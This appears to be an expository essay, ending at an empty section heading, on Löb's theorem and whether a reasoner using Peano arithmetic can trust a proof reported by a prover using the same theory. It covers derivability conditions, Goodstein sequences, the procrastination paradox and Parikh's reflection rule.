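# Trusting a proof found by a reasoner that uses your own formal theory

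## The inference and the logic needed to state it

A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. Suppose a reasoner that uses such a theory learns that another reasoner has proved a sentence in the same theory. The natural next step is to believe the sentence. However, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent theory containing ordinary arithmetic can justify this step in general. Logicians, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed ways to justify the step or do without it.

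### A machine and a display

Machine M reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers. M may perform a certain action once it has established a certain arithmetical sentence A, and not before. M carefully checks the program of another machine, a prover, and verifies that it searches for proofs using exactly the axioms of PA and displays "proved: A" only after finding a correct proof of A. Later, the prover displays "proved: A" but does not show the proof.

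It looks as if M may conclude A. If the prover had printed the proof, M would have checked it line by line and accepted A, and M already knows this. The prover uses M's own axioms, so it assumes nothing that M might dispute. M does not strictly need the prover, either. It could go through every PA proof in order of length, and since a proof of A exists, it would find one given enough time.

The example is a slightly changed version of one in the mathematician Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), where M itself built the other machine as an assistant. The prover has no bugs and displays nothing false about its search, and M knows this, so the ordinary reasons for doubting a report don't apply. Weaver argues that M still cannot infer A from the report by reasoning in its own theory, and that only the proof itself would help. Stating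 exactly what M lacks takes a little logic.

### Theories, proofs and truth

Most of PA's axioms are familiar from school. The successor of x, written x′, is the number that comes right after x. Zero is not the successor of any number, and two numbers with the same successor are the same number. For addition, x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, and multiplication has a similar pair of axioms. By induction, if 0 has some property, and the property always passes from a number to its successor, then every number has it. Induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each property that the language of arithmetic can express, but a program can tell whether a given sentence belongs to the family.

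A formal proof is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The last line is the theorem. For example, here is a proof of 1 + 1 = 2, with 0′ for 1 and 0″ for 2. The second addition axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. The first addition axiom gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Substituting 0′ for 0′ + 0 gives 0′ + 0′ = 0″. Checking the proof doesn't require understanding the symbols, so a machine can do it.

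A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory of the usual kind proves every sentence, so it is useless. A theory is sound if all its theorems about the natural numbers are true. Soundness implies consistency, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. A consistent theory can still be unsound, as an example below shows.

### Turning proofs into numbers

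PA can only express facts about numbers, so it has no words for proofs or provers. Kurt Gödel got round this in 1931 by coding sentences and proofs as numbers. The details of the code hardly matter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes, so long as a machine can convert an expression to its number and back. One way is to number the symbols and use those numbers as exponents of successive primes. If "0" has number 1 and "=" has number 2, the formula 0 = 0 is the sequence 1, 2, 1, and its code is 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 recovers the sequence. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way.

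Whether the number n codes a proof of the formula with code m is now a question of calculation, and PA is strong enough to do the calculation. There is a formula of arithmetic, Prf(x, y), such that PA proves Prf(n, m) whenever n does code a proof of the formula coded by m, and proves the negation whenever it does not. From this one defines

Prov(φ): there is a number x such that Prf(x, the code of φ).

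Where more than one theory is in play, a subscript shows which theory's proofs are in question, as in Prov_PA(φ).

If φ has a proof, a search will find it, and PA can then prove Prov(φ). Otherwise the search runs forever, and PA cannot in general prove that it does.

With Prov in hand, a theory T can express its own consistency, as the sentence "not Prov(0 = 1)", or Con(T). Soundness is harder. The obvious sentence would be "everything that T proves is true", but Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for the sentences of arithmetic. Logicians therefore use an infinite list of sentences, one for each φ:

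if Prov(φ), then φ.

This list is the soundness schema, also called the local reflection principle. When φ is 0 = 1, the instance amounts to "not Prov(0 = 1)", because T refutes 0 = 1. So T's consistency is one instance of the schema, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

The schema also gives "trust" an exact meaning. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), one proof system trusts another about φ if it proves the statement "if the other system proves φ, then φ is true". In these terms, M's problem is whether PA trusts itself about A.

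### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

For PA and any stronger theory T of the usual kind, Prov meets three requirements called the derivability conditions.

- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ). A finished proof is a particular number, and T can do the calculation that checks it.
- **D2.** T proves: if Prov(φ → ψ) and Prov(φ), then Prov(ψ). Put the two proofs end to end, add ψ as a last line, and the result is a proof of ψ.
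- **D3.** T proves: if Prov(φ), then Prov(Prov(φ)). This is D1 again, but now as a theorem of T.

D1 and D2 are easy to prove. D3 takes about a dozen pages of tedious work, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of lecture notes on logic, because one has to carry out the argument for D1 inside T. D1 applies only when there is an actual proof of φ. It is easy to misread as saying that T proves "if φ, then Prov(φ)", which would mean T proves that it can prove φ whenever φ is true.

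None of the three conditions leads from Prov(φ) back to φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that for at least some sentences the way back is closed:

Suppose T is a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can recognise. If Prov meets D1, D2 and D3, then T does not prove Con(T).

PA satisfies all of this if it is consistent. The conditions on Prov are needed because it matters how one expresses provability, as well as which sentences are provable. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised another formula that, for a consistent theory, holds of exactly the same sentences as Prov, but a theory can prove the "consistency" statement built from Rosser's formula.

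The theorem gives no reason to doubt PA, which Gerhard Gentzen proved consistent in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond PA's own. A proof of PA's consistency within PA would not be reassuring anyway, since an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency. But M already trusts PA. It wants to use the fact that A has a proof there, and the theorem takes away a premise that M needs for this ordinary work. Weaver similarly observes that logicians had long accepted that a reasoner cannot affirm the soundness of its own theory, and that this becomes more awkward once the reasoner has to act.

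### A proof of A, a proof that A has a proof, and the step between them

It is easy to run together three things that M might have.

M might have a proof of A, a list of sentences that ends in A. Then it can act.

M might instead have a proof of Prov(A). The last line of that proof is a sentence about the existence of a certain number, and A need not appear as a line anywhere in it. Weaver describes cases where a short argument shows that a proof of A exists, and even supplies a procedure for writing it out, but the proof of A is astronomically long.

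Anyone who looks at PA from outside can start from the premise that PA is sound. Then if PA proves Prov(A), Prov(A) is true, which means that PA proves A. This argument is correct, but M cannot prove the premise that PA is sound.

The soundness premise is needed because consistency alone does not make it safe to move from "φ has a proof" to φ. Let PA⁺ be PA with one new axiom, Prov_PA(0 = 1). Since PA does not prove its own consistency, adding the denial of its consistency produces no contradiction, so PA⁺ is consistent. But PA⁺ is not sound, because the new axiom is false. PA⁺ proves that 0 = 1 has a proof from PA's axioms, and hence from its own, which include them. For each particular number, it also proves that this number does not code such a proof from PA's axioms. A reasoner that used PA⁺ and moved freely from "φ has a proof" to φ would end up asserting 0 = 1. For the move to be safe,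 the theory must be right at least when it proves that something exists.

The only other thing M might have is a proof of the conditional "if Prov(A), then A". The conditional alone doesn't settle whether A is true, since A might have no proof. If M has already proved A, the conditional follows immediately and adds nothing. It would be useful only if M had no proof of A, which is M's position in front of the display. M's findings about the prover give it Prov(A) as a premise. By an elementary fact of logic, M can derive A from that premise within PA exactly when PA proves the conditional. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the conditional only if it also proves A. This holds even though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* stresses, everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true.

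### Peers, oneself and successors

The prover can be called a same-theory peer. It is another reasoner, known to prove only what M's own theory proves, and M receives its results without the proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this kind of trust "naturalistic trust" because the peer is part of M's natural surroundings, and Weaver keeps the name.

The same gap arises when M works alone. M may prove Prov(A) itself but find the proof of A too long to write out, and it still cannot infer A from Prov(A). Weaver calls the confidence M lacks here "reflective trust".

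A successor is a reasoner that an earlier one builds to act or reason in its place. Trusting a successor requires more than trusting a peer. In front of the display, M needs only one instance of the soundness schema, for one sentence, and if all else fails it can ask to see the proof. A builder has to approve its successor before the successor has proved anything, so it needs confidence in whatever the successor may later prove and act on. The builder also cannot work out in advance everything a more intelligent successor will do, because a successor it could predict completely would not be more intelligent. There are also questions about whether the successor has the right goals, which have nothing to do with provability. What follows deals mainly with the peer, because that case already contains the whole logical difficulty and has fewer other complications.

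### Where the question came from

A version of the question came up in work on predicativism, the view that sets must be built up from below out of things already defined, before anyone put it in terms of machines. Solomon Feferman and Kurt Schütte had argued that predicative reasoning can reach only those infinite ordinals, which measure the lengths of well-ordered sequences, that lie below one called Γ₀. Weaver's *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2005) attacked this claim with a general objection that he described as old. Suppose we can show that a rational person would accept each statement in some collection. Then that person should be able to see this too, and go beyond the collection, for instance by asserting that it is consistent. A defender of the limit might reply that the person sees that every statement in the collection has an acceptable proof, but cannot pass from this to accepting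 them all. Weaver found it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs that would block this step. M, reasoning in PA, is blocked at a very similar point.

The version with machines comes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). Their main concern was how a program could approve the construction of a successor much like itself, which would approve another, and so on, with the goals intact throughout. If each step carries its own small chance of disaster, the chances add up over many steps. They looked at proof because it avoids this problem as long as the axioms are true. They chose first-order logic, the kind in which PA is written, because logicians had already worked out how to reason in it about its own proofs. According to the announcement of the draft, however, first-order logic fits most real environments poorly.

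In the discussion under the announcement, one commenter asked why this model of a self-improving program should matter more than the vast number of others. The reply was that a crude formal model at least lets one state what it cannot do, which one can't do without a model. That seems a reasonable defence of studying the question, but it doesn't show that practical systems will meet the problem in this form.

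The following year, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed the difficulty among open problems as the "Löbian obstacle". They wanted a machine to be able to infer that its successor's reasoning is sound, because the successor reasons much as the machine does and the machine's own reasoning is sound. They also considered whether the difficulty is an artefact of formal logic that would disappear for reasoners that use probabilities, and reported that many of the same obstacles had carried over straightforwardly to early attempts at a probabilistic logic.

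## A theorem prover's display: how Löb's theorem blocks the inference

### The step M cannot take

Here is M's reasoning in front of the display, line by line:

1. The display shows "proved: A".
2. The prover displays this only after finding a correct proof of A from the axioms of PA.
3. So a proof of A from the axioms of PA exists.
4. Some number codes that proof, so Prov(A).
5. So A.

Line 1 is an observation, and M established line 2 by checking the prover's program. Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and line 4 restates it in arithmetic. Line 5 does not follow, because M also needs the sentence "if Prov(A), then A", which the earlier lines do not establish.

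Line 5 does not follow immediately from line 4, even if a proof guarantees its conclusion, because line 4 states only that a number with a certain property exists, without giving the number. If M had the number, it could decode it and read the proof. The step from line 3 to line 4 also loses the information that the number is an ordinary finite one. M learned about a real proof, which a real machine found in finitely many steps, but line 4 cannot express this finiteness. The axioms of PA hold for the natural numbers, but also for other structures that contain extra elements beyond 0, 0′, 0″ and so on. If a sentence φ has no real proof, there may be a structure in which one of these extra elements satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of φ" while φ is false.

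### Löb's theorem and its proof

Perhaps M could prove "if Prov(A), then A" separately. Löb's theorem settles when this is possible.

The theorem answered a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence that is equivalent to its own unprovability, and had shown that a consistent theory cannot prove it. Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. It is hard to see what could make such a sentence true or false. Three years later Löb showed that the theory always proves H, by way of a more general result:

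Suppose T contains enough arithmetic, a computer can recognise its axioms, and Prov meets D1, D2 and D3. Then T proves φ whenever it proves "if Prov(φ), then φ".

The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* presents as a proof that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true ...". Suppose S is true. Then, by what S states, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what S states, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces truth with provability and "Santa Claus exists" with φ.

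It therefore needs a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if Prov(L), then φ". We can build such a sentence in arithmetic, although its definition looks circular. Let s(n) be the code of the sentence that results from putting the number n for x in the formula whose code is n. The function s is computable, so arithmetic can express it. For any formula C(x), let k be the code of the formula C(s(x)). Putting k for x gives the sentence C(s(k)), whose code is s(k). So C(s(k)) holds exactly when its own code has the property C. Logicians call this result the diagonal lemma. Taking "if Prov(x), then φ" as C(x) gives L.

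In the proof below, → stands for "if … then" and ↔ for "if and only if".

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (Prov(L) → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (Prov(L) → φ) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | Prov(L → (Prov(L) → φ)) | D1, from line 2 |
| 4 | Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → φ) | D2, from line 3 |
| 5 | Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(φ)) | D2, from line 4 |
| 6 | Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)) | D3 |
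| 7 | Prov(L) → Prov(φ) | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Prov(φ) → φ | the assumption of the theorem |
| 9 | Prov(L) → φ | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | Prov(L) | D1, from line 10 |
| 12 | φ | lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ, even a false one. They show only that if L has a proof, φ has one too. The assumption on line 8 lets T go from "φ has a proof" to φ, which gives line 9. Line 9 is equivalent to L, so T has proved L, and φ follows in a few more steps.

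We can now answer Henkin's question with Löb's theorem. Since T proves that H is equivalent to Prov(H), it proves "if Prov(H), then H", and so, by the theorem, it proves H.

Anyone who has a proof of "if Prov(φ), then φ" can also follow the table to write out a proof of φ with modest extra work. A does have a proof, so PA also proves "if Prov(A), then A", but M has neither proof. If M found a proof of the conditional, it could also prove A and would no longer need the display.

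### A shorter proof from Gödel's theorem

Sevilla Molina's *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* derives Löb's theorem from Gödel's second theorem in a few lines. Suppose again that T proves "if Prov(φ), then φ". Then T also proves "if not φ, then not Prov(φ)". So the theory T + not-φ, which is T with the negation of φ as a new axiom, proves "not Prov(φ)", meaning that T does not prove φ.

If T + not-φ were inconsistent, T would prove φ by contradiction. T can prove this implication, because it is a simple fact about rearranging proofs. Since T + not-φ proves that T does not prove φ, it also proves that T + not-φ is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, T + not-φ can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So T + not-φ is inconsistent, and T proves φ.

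Sevilla Molina leaves out the step about rearranging proofs. The argument needs this step because Prov(φ) is about proofs in T, while the argument has to apply Gödel's theorem to T + not-φ.

Nobody seems sure who found this proof. In a mailing-list discussion, Koskensilta (2012, *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*) noted that the logicians George Boolos and Craig Smorynski credited Saul Kripke, while Torkel Franzén credited Georg Kreisel. Smorynski (2012) replied that this was not quite right. He had rediscovered the proof by accident in about 1974 and heard from Dana Scott that it was Kreisel's, but Kreisel denied ever having seen it. The earliest discovery Smorynski knew of was Kripke's, in 1967. Heck (2012) added that Boolos remembered Kripke explaining the argument in a restaurant in 1966.

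### Zero equals one, and an unsettled lemma

Let φ be 0 = 1. This instance of the soundness schema amounts to Con(T), so a theory that proved its own schema would prove its own consistency. It would also prove 0 = 1, by Löb's theorem. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is therefore a special case of Löb's.

M will never need this instance in practice, because a prover that works correctly in a consistent theory never displays "proved: 0 = 1". One might hope to drop this instance and keep the useful ones.

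The useful ones are no easier to prove. Let B be a lemma about prime numbers that M has not settled. Before the prover starts, M wants to establish that it may believe the display if "proved: B" appears. To do this, it must prove "if Prov(B), then B". If it succeeds, the twelve lines above give it a proof of B, and M has settled the lemma without running the prover. If B has no proof in T, M cannot prove the conditional.

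To accept a proof of either answer, M also needs "if Prov(not B), then not B". Löb's theorem then gives it a proof of "not B" as well as B, so no consistent theory can prove both conditionals, whatever B is. A consistent reasoner therefore cannot commit in advance to believing whichever answer a peer using the same theory proves, even for a single yes-or-no question.

### What M can still do

M can still ask the prover for the proof, check it and then act. Weaver considers this case of naturalistic trust a paradox because M already knows what the result of the check will be but still has to carry out all of it.

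If the prover has deleted the proof, M can do its own search through the proofs of PA. It can derive that the search will succeed, since Prov(A) means that the search ends. But M cannot tell how long the search will take, because the display gives no bound on the length of the proof.

So far, M only has to repeat work. This may be tolerable, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. In Weaver's paradox of reflective trust, however, the proof of A is astronomically long, so the work is impossible.

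Weaver gives no example of such a sentence, but Gödel's 1936 work on the lengths of proofs suggests one. Let N be a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "G has no proof in PA with fewer than N symbols".

Suppose G had a proof with fewer than N symbols. PA could verify that proof and so refute G, which means PA would prove both G and its negation. Since PA is consistent, G has no such proof, and so G is true. PA does prove G, because a proof in PA can go through every string of fewer than N symbols and verify that none of them is a proof of G. But any proof of G has at least N symbols, and the observable universe has far too few atoms to write one down.

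Prov(G), however, has a short proof in PA. If G has a proof with fewer than N symbols, then it has a proof. If it doesn't, checking all the strings with fewer than N symbols will confirm this and so prove G. M can easily follow this argument, which gives it a proof of Prov(G) and exact instructions for writing out a proof of G, but it still cannot assert G.

An outsider who accepts that PA is sound can conclude G at once. As before, soundness guarantees that PA proves φ whenever it proves Prov(φ), but PA does not necessarily prove that this regularity holds. The regularity means that PA has a proof of G, but it gives M no line it could write to get from Prov(G) to G.

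### When every case has a proof

M's designers might let M act on Prov(A) as it would on A. That would deal with the cases so far, but not with another that Weaver describes, in which M may act only once it has established "for every n, A(n)".

It is unsurprising for a theory to prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on without proving the general statement. In Weaver's example, one can check longer and longer stretches of the digits of π for a run of a hundred nines without any single reason covering all of them. It is puzzling when M has proved that every instance has a proof, that is, "for every n, Prov(A(n))", because it seems M should then be able to conclude "for every n, A(n)".

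Goodstein sequences, named after Reuben Goodstein, show that PA cannot always do this. Start with a number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, writing the exponents in the same way, and the exponents of those exponents, until no number larger than 2 appears. Then replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in the same way with base 3, replace every 3 by 4, subtract 1, and continue until the sequence reaches 0. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins like this:

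| Base | Number | Written in the base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

The numbers grow for a very long time, but this sequence does reach 0, after about 7 × 10^121,210,694 terms. Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. The last column of the table shows the idea behind the proof. Replacing the base with ω, the first infinite ordinal, turns each number into an ordinal. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller, so the ordinals fall at every step even while the numbers rise. A falling sequence of ordinals cannot go on forever, so the sequence must end, and it can end only at 0.

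Let A(n) be the sentence "the Goodstein sequence that starts from n reaches 0". PA proves A(n) for any particular n. One way is to calculate every term, but a more uniform method uses the ordinals in the proof. These all lie below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. One can calculate from n how tall a tower of ω's must be to exceed all the ordinals for its sequence. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) recalls Gentzen's result that PA proves induction up to any fixed ordinal below ε₀. A single recipe therefore gives a proof of A(n) for each n, and PA proves that the recipe works. So PA proves "for every n, Prov(A(n))".

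Yet Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove "for every n, A(n)". The recipe's proofs need taller towers as n grows, and no single PA proof covers all the towers.

In *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, Rathjen (2014) connects this fact to Gödel's second theorem. Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA and described a procedure that would turn any PA proof of a contradiction into another such proof with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, repeating the procedure would give an endless falling sequence of ordinals. So if no such sequence exists, PA is consistent, and PA can prove this conditional. Goodstein showed that the absence of endless falling sequences is equivalent to all his sequences reaching 0. If PA could prove that they do, it could prove its own consistency.

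In this argument the base may rise by more than 1 at each step, according to a rule that a simple kind of program can calculate. The argument is harder for the sequences above, where the base always rises by exactly 1. Rathjen thinks that Goodstein came very close to the unprovability result in 1944. The original version of Goodstein's paper claimed that PA could not prove the theorem. The referee, Paul Bernays, pointed out that the theorem as stated was about all possible sequences and that PA cannot express such a statement, so Goodstein removed the claim.

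For the wider class of sequences, the exact assumption PA lacks is its own 1-consistency. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) gives a theorem that PA proves the equivalence of two statements, that the sequences all reach 0 and that PA is 1-consistent. Roughly, PA is 1-consistent if every search that PA proves will succeed does succeed, which is a limited form of soundness. With this assumption, M could reason that PA proves of each sequence that it reaches 0, so each sequence does reach 0. PA cannot prove its own 1-consistency, so M cannot reason this way.

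Asking for the proof does not help M here, because PA cannot prove the general statement. M can write out a proof for any starting number someone names, and has proved that it always can, but the action is still forbidden.

Could a better theory close the gap? Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory S might prove "for every n, A(n)" whenever it proves "for every n, Prov(A(n))". Weaver shows that if a computer can recognise the axioms of S and S can reproduce the reasoning of PA, then S can have this property only by being inconsistent. The argument, which Feferman had used in 1962, takes A(n) to be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S", and runs inside S as follows:

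- Take any number n. Either it codes a proof of 0 = 1 in S or it does not.
- If it does not, a finite calculation shows this, and S can carry out the calculation. So S proves A(n).
- If it does, then S is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including A(n).
- Either way, S proves A(n). So for every n, Prov(A(n)).

S can prove all of this without assuming its own consistency. If S had the property that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, it would also prove that no n codes a proof of 0 = 1, which is Con(S). By Gödel's second theorem, S would then be inconsistent.

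This result is stronger than Löb's theorem in one respect. PA proves φ whenever it proves Prov(φ), even though it cannot in general prove that Prov(φ) implies φ. This pattern fails for statements about every n. For some φ, every consistent theory of this kind proves that φ(n) is provable for every n but does not prove that φ(n) holds for every n.

### Three mistaken diagnoses

M's difficulty lies in the step from Prov(A) to A, and it arises even when M works alone. A careful reasoner should allow for a faulty chip in the prover, but that doubt concerns the earlier step from the display to Prov(A), which the example grants. Doubts about hardware also would not explain why printing the proof helps, since M needs working hardware to check it.

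Giving M a stronger theory than PA does not solve the problem, because Löb's theorem is not specific to PA. *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (2023) states it for a general theory T, along with the derivability conditions. It applies, for example, to ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can formalise most of their work. Suppose that M uses ZFC and adds Con(ZFC) as an axiom. The new theory does not prove its own consistency, so M could add that as well, and so on. Each theory can settle questions that the previous one left open, but a prover that uses the same theory as M always poses the same problem. Strength is, if anything, part of the problem, since the argument works only for theories strong enough to prove D2 and D3.

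The problem can also arise in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which Ahrenbach (2024) examines in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. In many of them, the agent knows every theorem of the logic, knows the logical consequences of what it knows, and knows that it knows whatever it knows. These principles correspond to D1, D2 and D3. If the logic also contains a sentence like L, the proof of Löb's theorem goes through with "the agent knows" in place of Prov. Logics of knowledge usually have an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and it would then follow that the agent knows every statement, including false ones. The usual logic of belief instead has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, from which Ahrenbach derives an inconsistency.

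A defender of these logics can answer that they don't contain sentences like L. Ahrenbach replies that people can think about such sentences, and that logicians often add a notion of common knowledge that already refers to itself: something is common knowledge if it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge. The first reply is somewhat convincing. The second is weaker, because standard logics with common knowledge are consistent, so this kind of self-reference can't be enough to produce L. Still, Ahrenbach's argument shows that the combination of self-reference and the three principles is what matters, and PA is just one example of it.

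The remaining suggestion is to give M a truth predicate, which PA lacks and which might let M state that everything PA proves is true. Suppose that T has a predicate W and proves "W(φ) if and only if φ" for every sentence φ, including those that contain W. *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that W then meets D1, D2 and D3. The proof of Löb's theorem uses only these properties of Prov, so the theorem holds for W too. Since T also proves "if W(φ), then φ" for every φ, it follows that T proves every sentence.

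A weaker truth predicate, which applies only to sentences of ordinary arithmetic, is safe. With suitable axioms for it, M can prove that all theorems of PA are true, and can then trust a prover that uses only PA. But M now reasons in a larger theory than PA. A prover working in this larger theory might use the truth predicate in its proofs, and M would again be unable to infer from the display that the displayed theorem is true. Weaver also considers Kripke's truth predicate, which applies to some of the sentences containing it, but this doesn't help because Löb's theorem also applies to the theory that includes it.

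## An endless chain of thesis advisers: why someone must have the actual proof

### The parable

In 2013 Benja Fallenstein, one of the researchers who later listed the Löbian obstacle among open problems, told a story in which M's caution begins to look sensible. A young mathematician tells a colleague that he can easily solve his problem using a certain theorem. He finds the theorem surprising and asks for the proof. She replies that she heard the theorem from her thesis adviser, and that she has made sure her adviser uses exactly the same system of reasoning as she does and states a theorem only after checking it. He asks how the adviser proved it. She says the adviser heard it from another adviser, after making the same checks, and so on. Human history has no beginning in the story, so the chain of advisers has no first member. The colleague objects that nobody has ever proved the theorem.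 She answers that infinitely many people have proved it, each with a slightly different proof because each relied on a different adviser.

Each mathematician in the chain reasons much as M would like to. She accepts the theorem because she knows that someone who uses her own system has accepted it. This reasoning doesn't depend on the theorem's content, so it would work equally well for 0 = 1. If every reasoner could believe whatever a peer using the same theory had accepted, a whole community could believe something that nobody ever had a reason to believe. So we shouldn't want to allow all of the reasoning that Löb's theorem rules out.

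M's case differs from the advisers' in that the prover accepts only proofs from the axioms of PA, while the advisers count each other's word as proof. So there is a real proof one step behind the display. It would be good to have a principle that allows M's inference and rules out the advisers'.

### Putting off a task forever

The same problem can arise with an endless future. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a program whose goal is to get a button pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code. It presses by default and waits only if it can prove that waiting is at least as good.

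The procrastination paradox arises if the program may assume that whatever it proves later will be true. It can then reason, "If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is at least as good as pressing. Any such proof will be right, so I will still press the button eventually. Waiting now therefore does no harm." So it waits, repeats this reasoning at every later step, and never presses the button.

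A program that uses ZFC without the extra assumption cannot finish the argument, because ZFC does not prove that its own theorems are true. The program therefore presses the button by default. So Fallenstein and Soares regard the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox, and they warn that a good way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. This warning matters in practice because the informal argument needs only enough trust in one's later reasoning, and formal versions of it had already exposed problems in two attempts to get around the obstacle.

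### Do endless chains matter?

Commenters on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubted that, in real life, programs could leave the button to their successors forever. The argument about the button has an inductive step but no base case, and it goes wrong only if the line of successors can continue without end. In a finite universe, or if the first program builds in a countdown, the button will eventually be pressed.

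Fallenstein had anticipated this objection in 2013 and agreed that the real world is probably finite. But theories such as PA and ZFC can describe infinite worlds in well-understood mathematics, and a reasoner's theory has to give correct answers about those worlds too. Otherwise someone could turn the story of the advisers into a formal proof of a contradiction. Fallenstein's example is a theory PA*, which is PA plus the axiom "if PA* proves φ, then φ" for every φ. The diagonal lemma makes this self-referential definition possible. By Löb's theorem, PA* proves every sentence, whatever the size of the universe.

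The contradiction needs only a short loop, not an endless chain of advisers. In the twelve-line proof of Löb's theorem, line 8 is the assumption that any proof of φ can be trusted. Line 7 shows how to get a proof of φ from a proof of L. The proof of L on line 10 uses line 8, so the assumption is applied to a proof of φ that itself depends on the assumption.

This seems a good answer to the objection when it comes to blanket trust. But it gives M no reason to distrust the display, which is backed by a proof.

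### The reflection rule

The soundness schema expresses trust in a theory through added axioms. A more cautious way is to add the reflection rule, which lets a reasoner write down φ once it has proved Prov(φ). For PA, logicians call this Parikh's rule, after Rohit Parikh, who studied it in 1971.

The schema gives the reasoner a sentence, "if Prov(φ), then φ", which it can use anywhere, including in an argument that begins "suppose φ has a proof". The similar-looking rule applies only to a line that the reasoner has already proved, and Harrison (1996) stresses in *Metatheory and reflection* that this line must not depend on any hypothesis. If the reasoner could use the rule under a hypothesis, it could assume Prov(φ), apply the rule to get φ, and conclude "if Prov(φ), then φ", which no longer depends on the assumption. Doing this for every φ would give it the whole soundness schema for PA,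 including Con(PA).

With the restriction in place, adding the rule to a sound theory T gives no new theorems. In any proof that uses the rule, the first use goes from Prov(φ) to φ. Everything before that step is an ordinary proof in T, so T proves Prov(φ). Since T is sound, φ also has an ordinary proof in T. Replacing the step with that proof leaves one fewer use of the rule, and repeating this removes the rest.

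Harrison (1995) observes in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* that the argument works if T is 1-consistent, even if T is not fully sound, since Prov(φ) only means that a search succeeds. Plain consistency is not enough, because PA⁺, described earlier, is consistent but would prove 0 = 1 if it used the rule.

Henk and Pakhomov (2016) note in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* that PA with Parikh's rule has the same theorems as PA, but that PA cannot prove this.

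Although the reflection rule adds no theorems, it can make proofs much shorter. Rob Arthan asked on a mailing list for logicians whether there was any theoretical reason to expect this, and Solovay (2007) replied in *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up* with an example he called well known. Its sentence Φ resembles G above, but the limit is J(1000) and applies to the code of the proof. Here J(0) = 0 and J(n + 1) is 2 to the power J(n), so J(5) is 65,536 and later values are enormous. Without the rule, every proof of Φ has a code of at least J(1000), but Prov(Φ) has a proof with a code below J(10). The rule then proves Φ in one more line.

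The saving can also exceed any limit set by a computable function that PA can prove always gives a value. For any such function f, Solovay says that a slight change to the argument produces a theorem whose smallest proof has a code greater than f(m), where m is the code of the smallest proof that the theorem has a proof.

### What the rule does for M

The rule solves M's problem with G, because M has already proved Prov(G) and can now write down G.

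The display is a slightly harder case. M has inferred Prov(A) from something it saw, without proving it in PA, and a strict reading of the rule doesn't cover that. The designers would have to let M treat a report from a verified prover as an extra axiom. If the report is correct, this is harmless, since A has a proof in PA and M only skips the work of finding it. If a fault in the screen produced the report, M may believe something false, but relying on any instrument carries that risk.

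M still cannot commit itself in advance. Before the prover starts on the unsettled lemma B, "the prover will display B" is only a hypothesis, and the rule doesn't let M infer from it that B is true. M has to wait until the prover displays B. Someone building a successor can't wait like this, so the rule helps much more with peers than with successors.

### Can the rule cover its own use?

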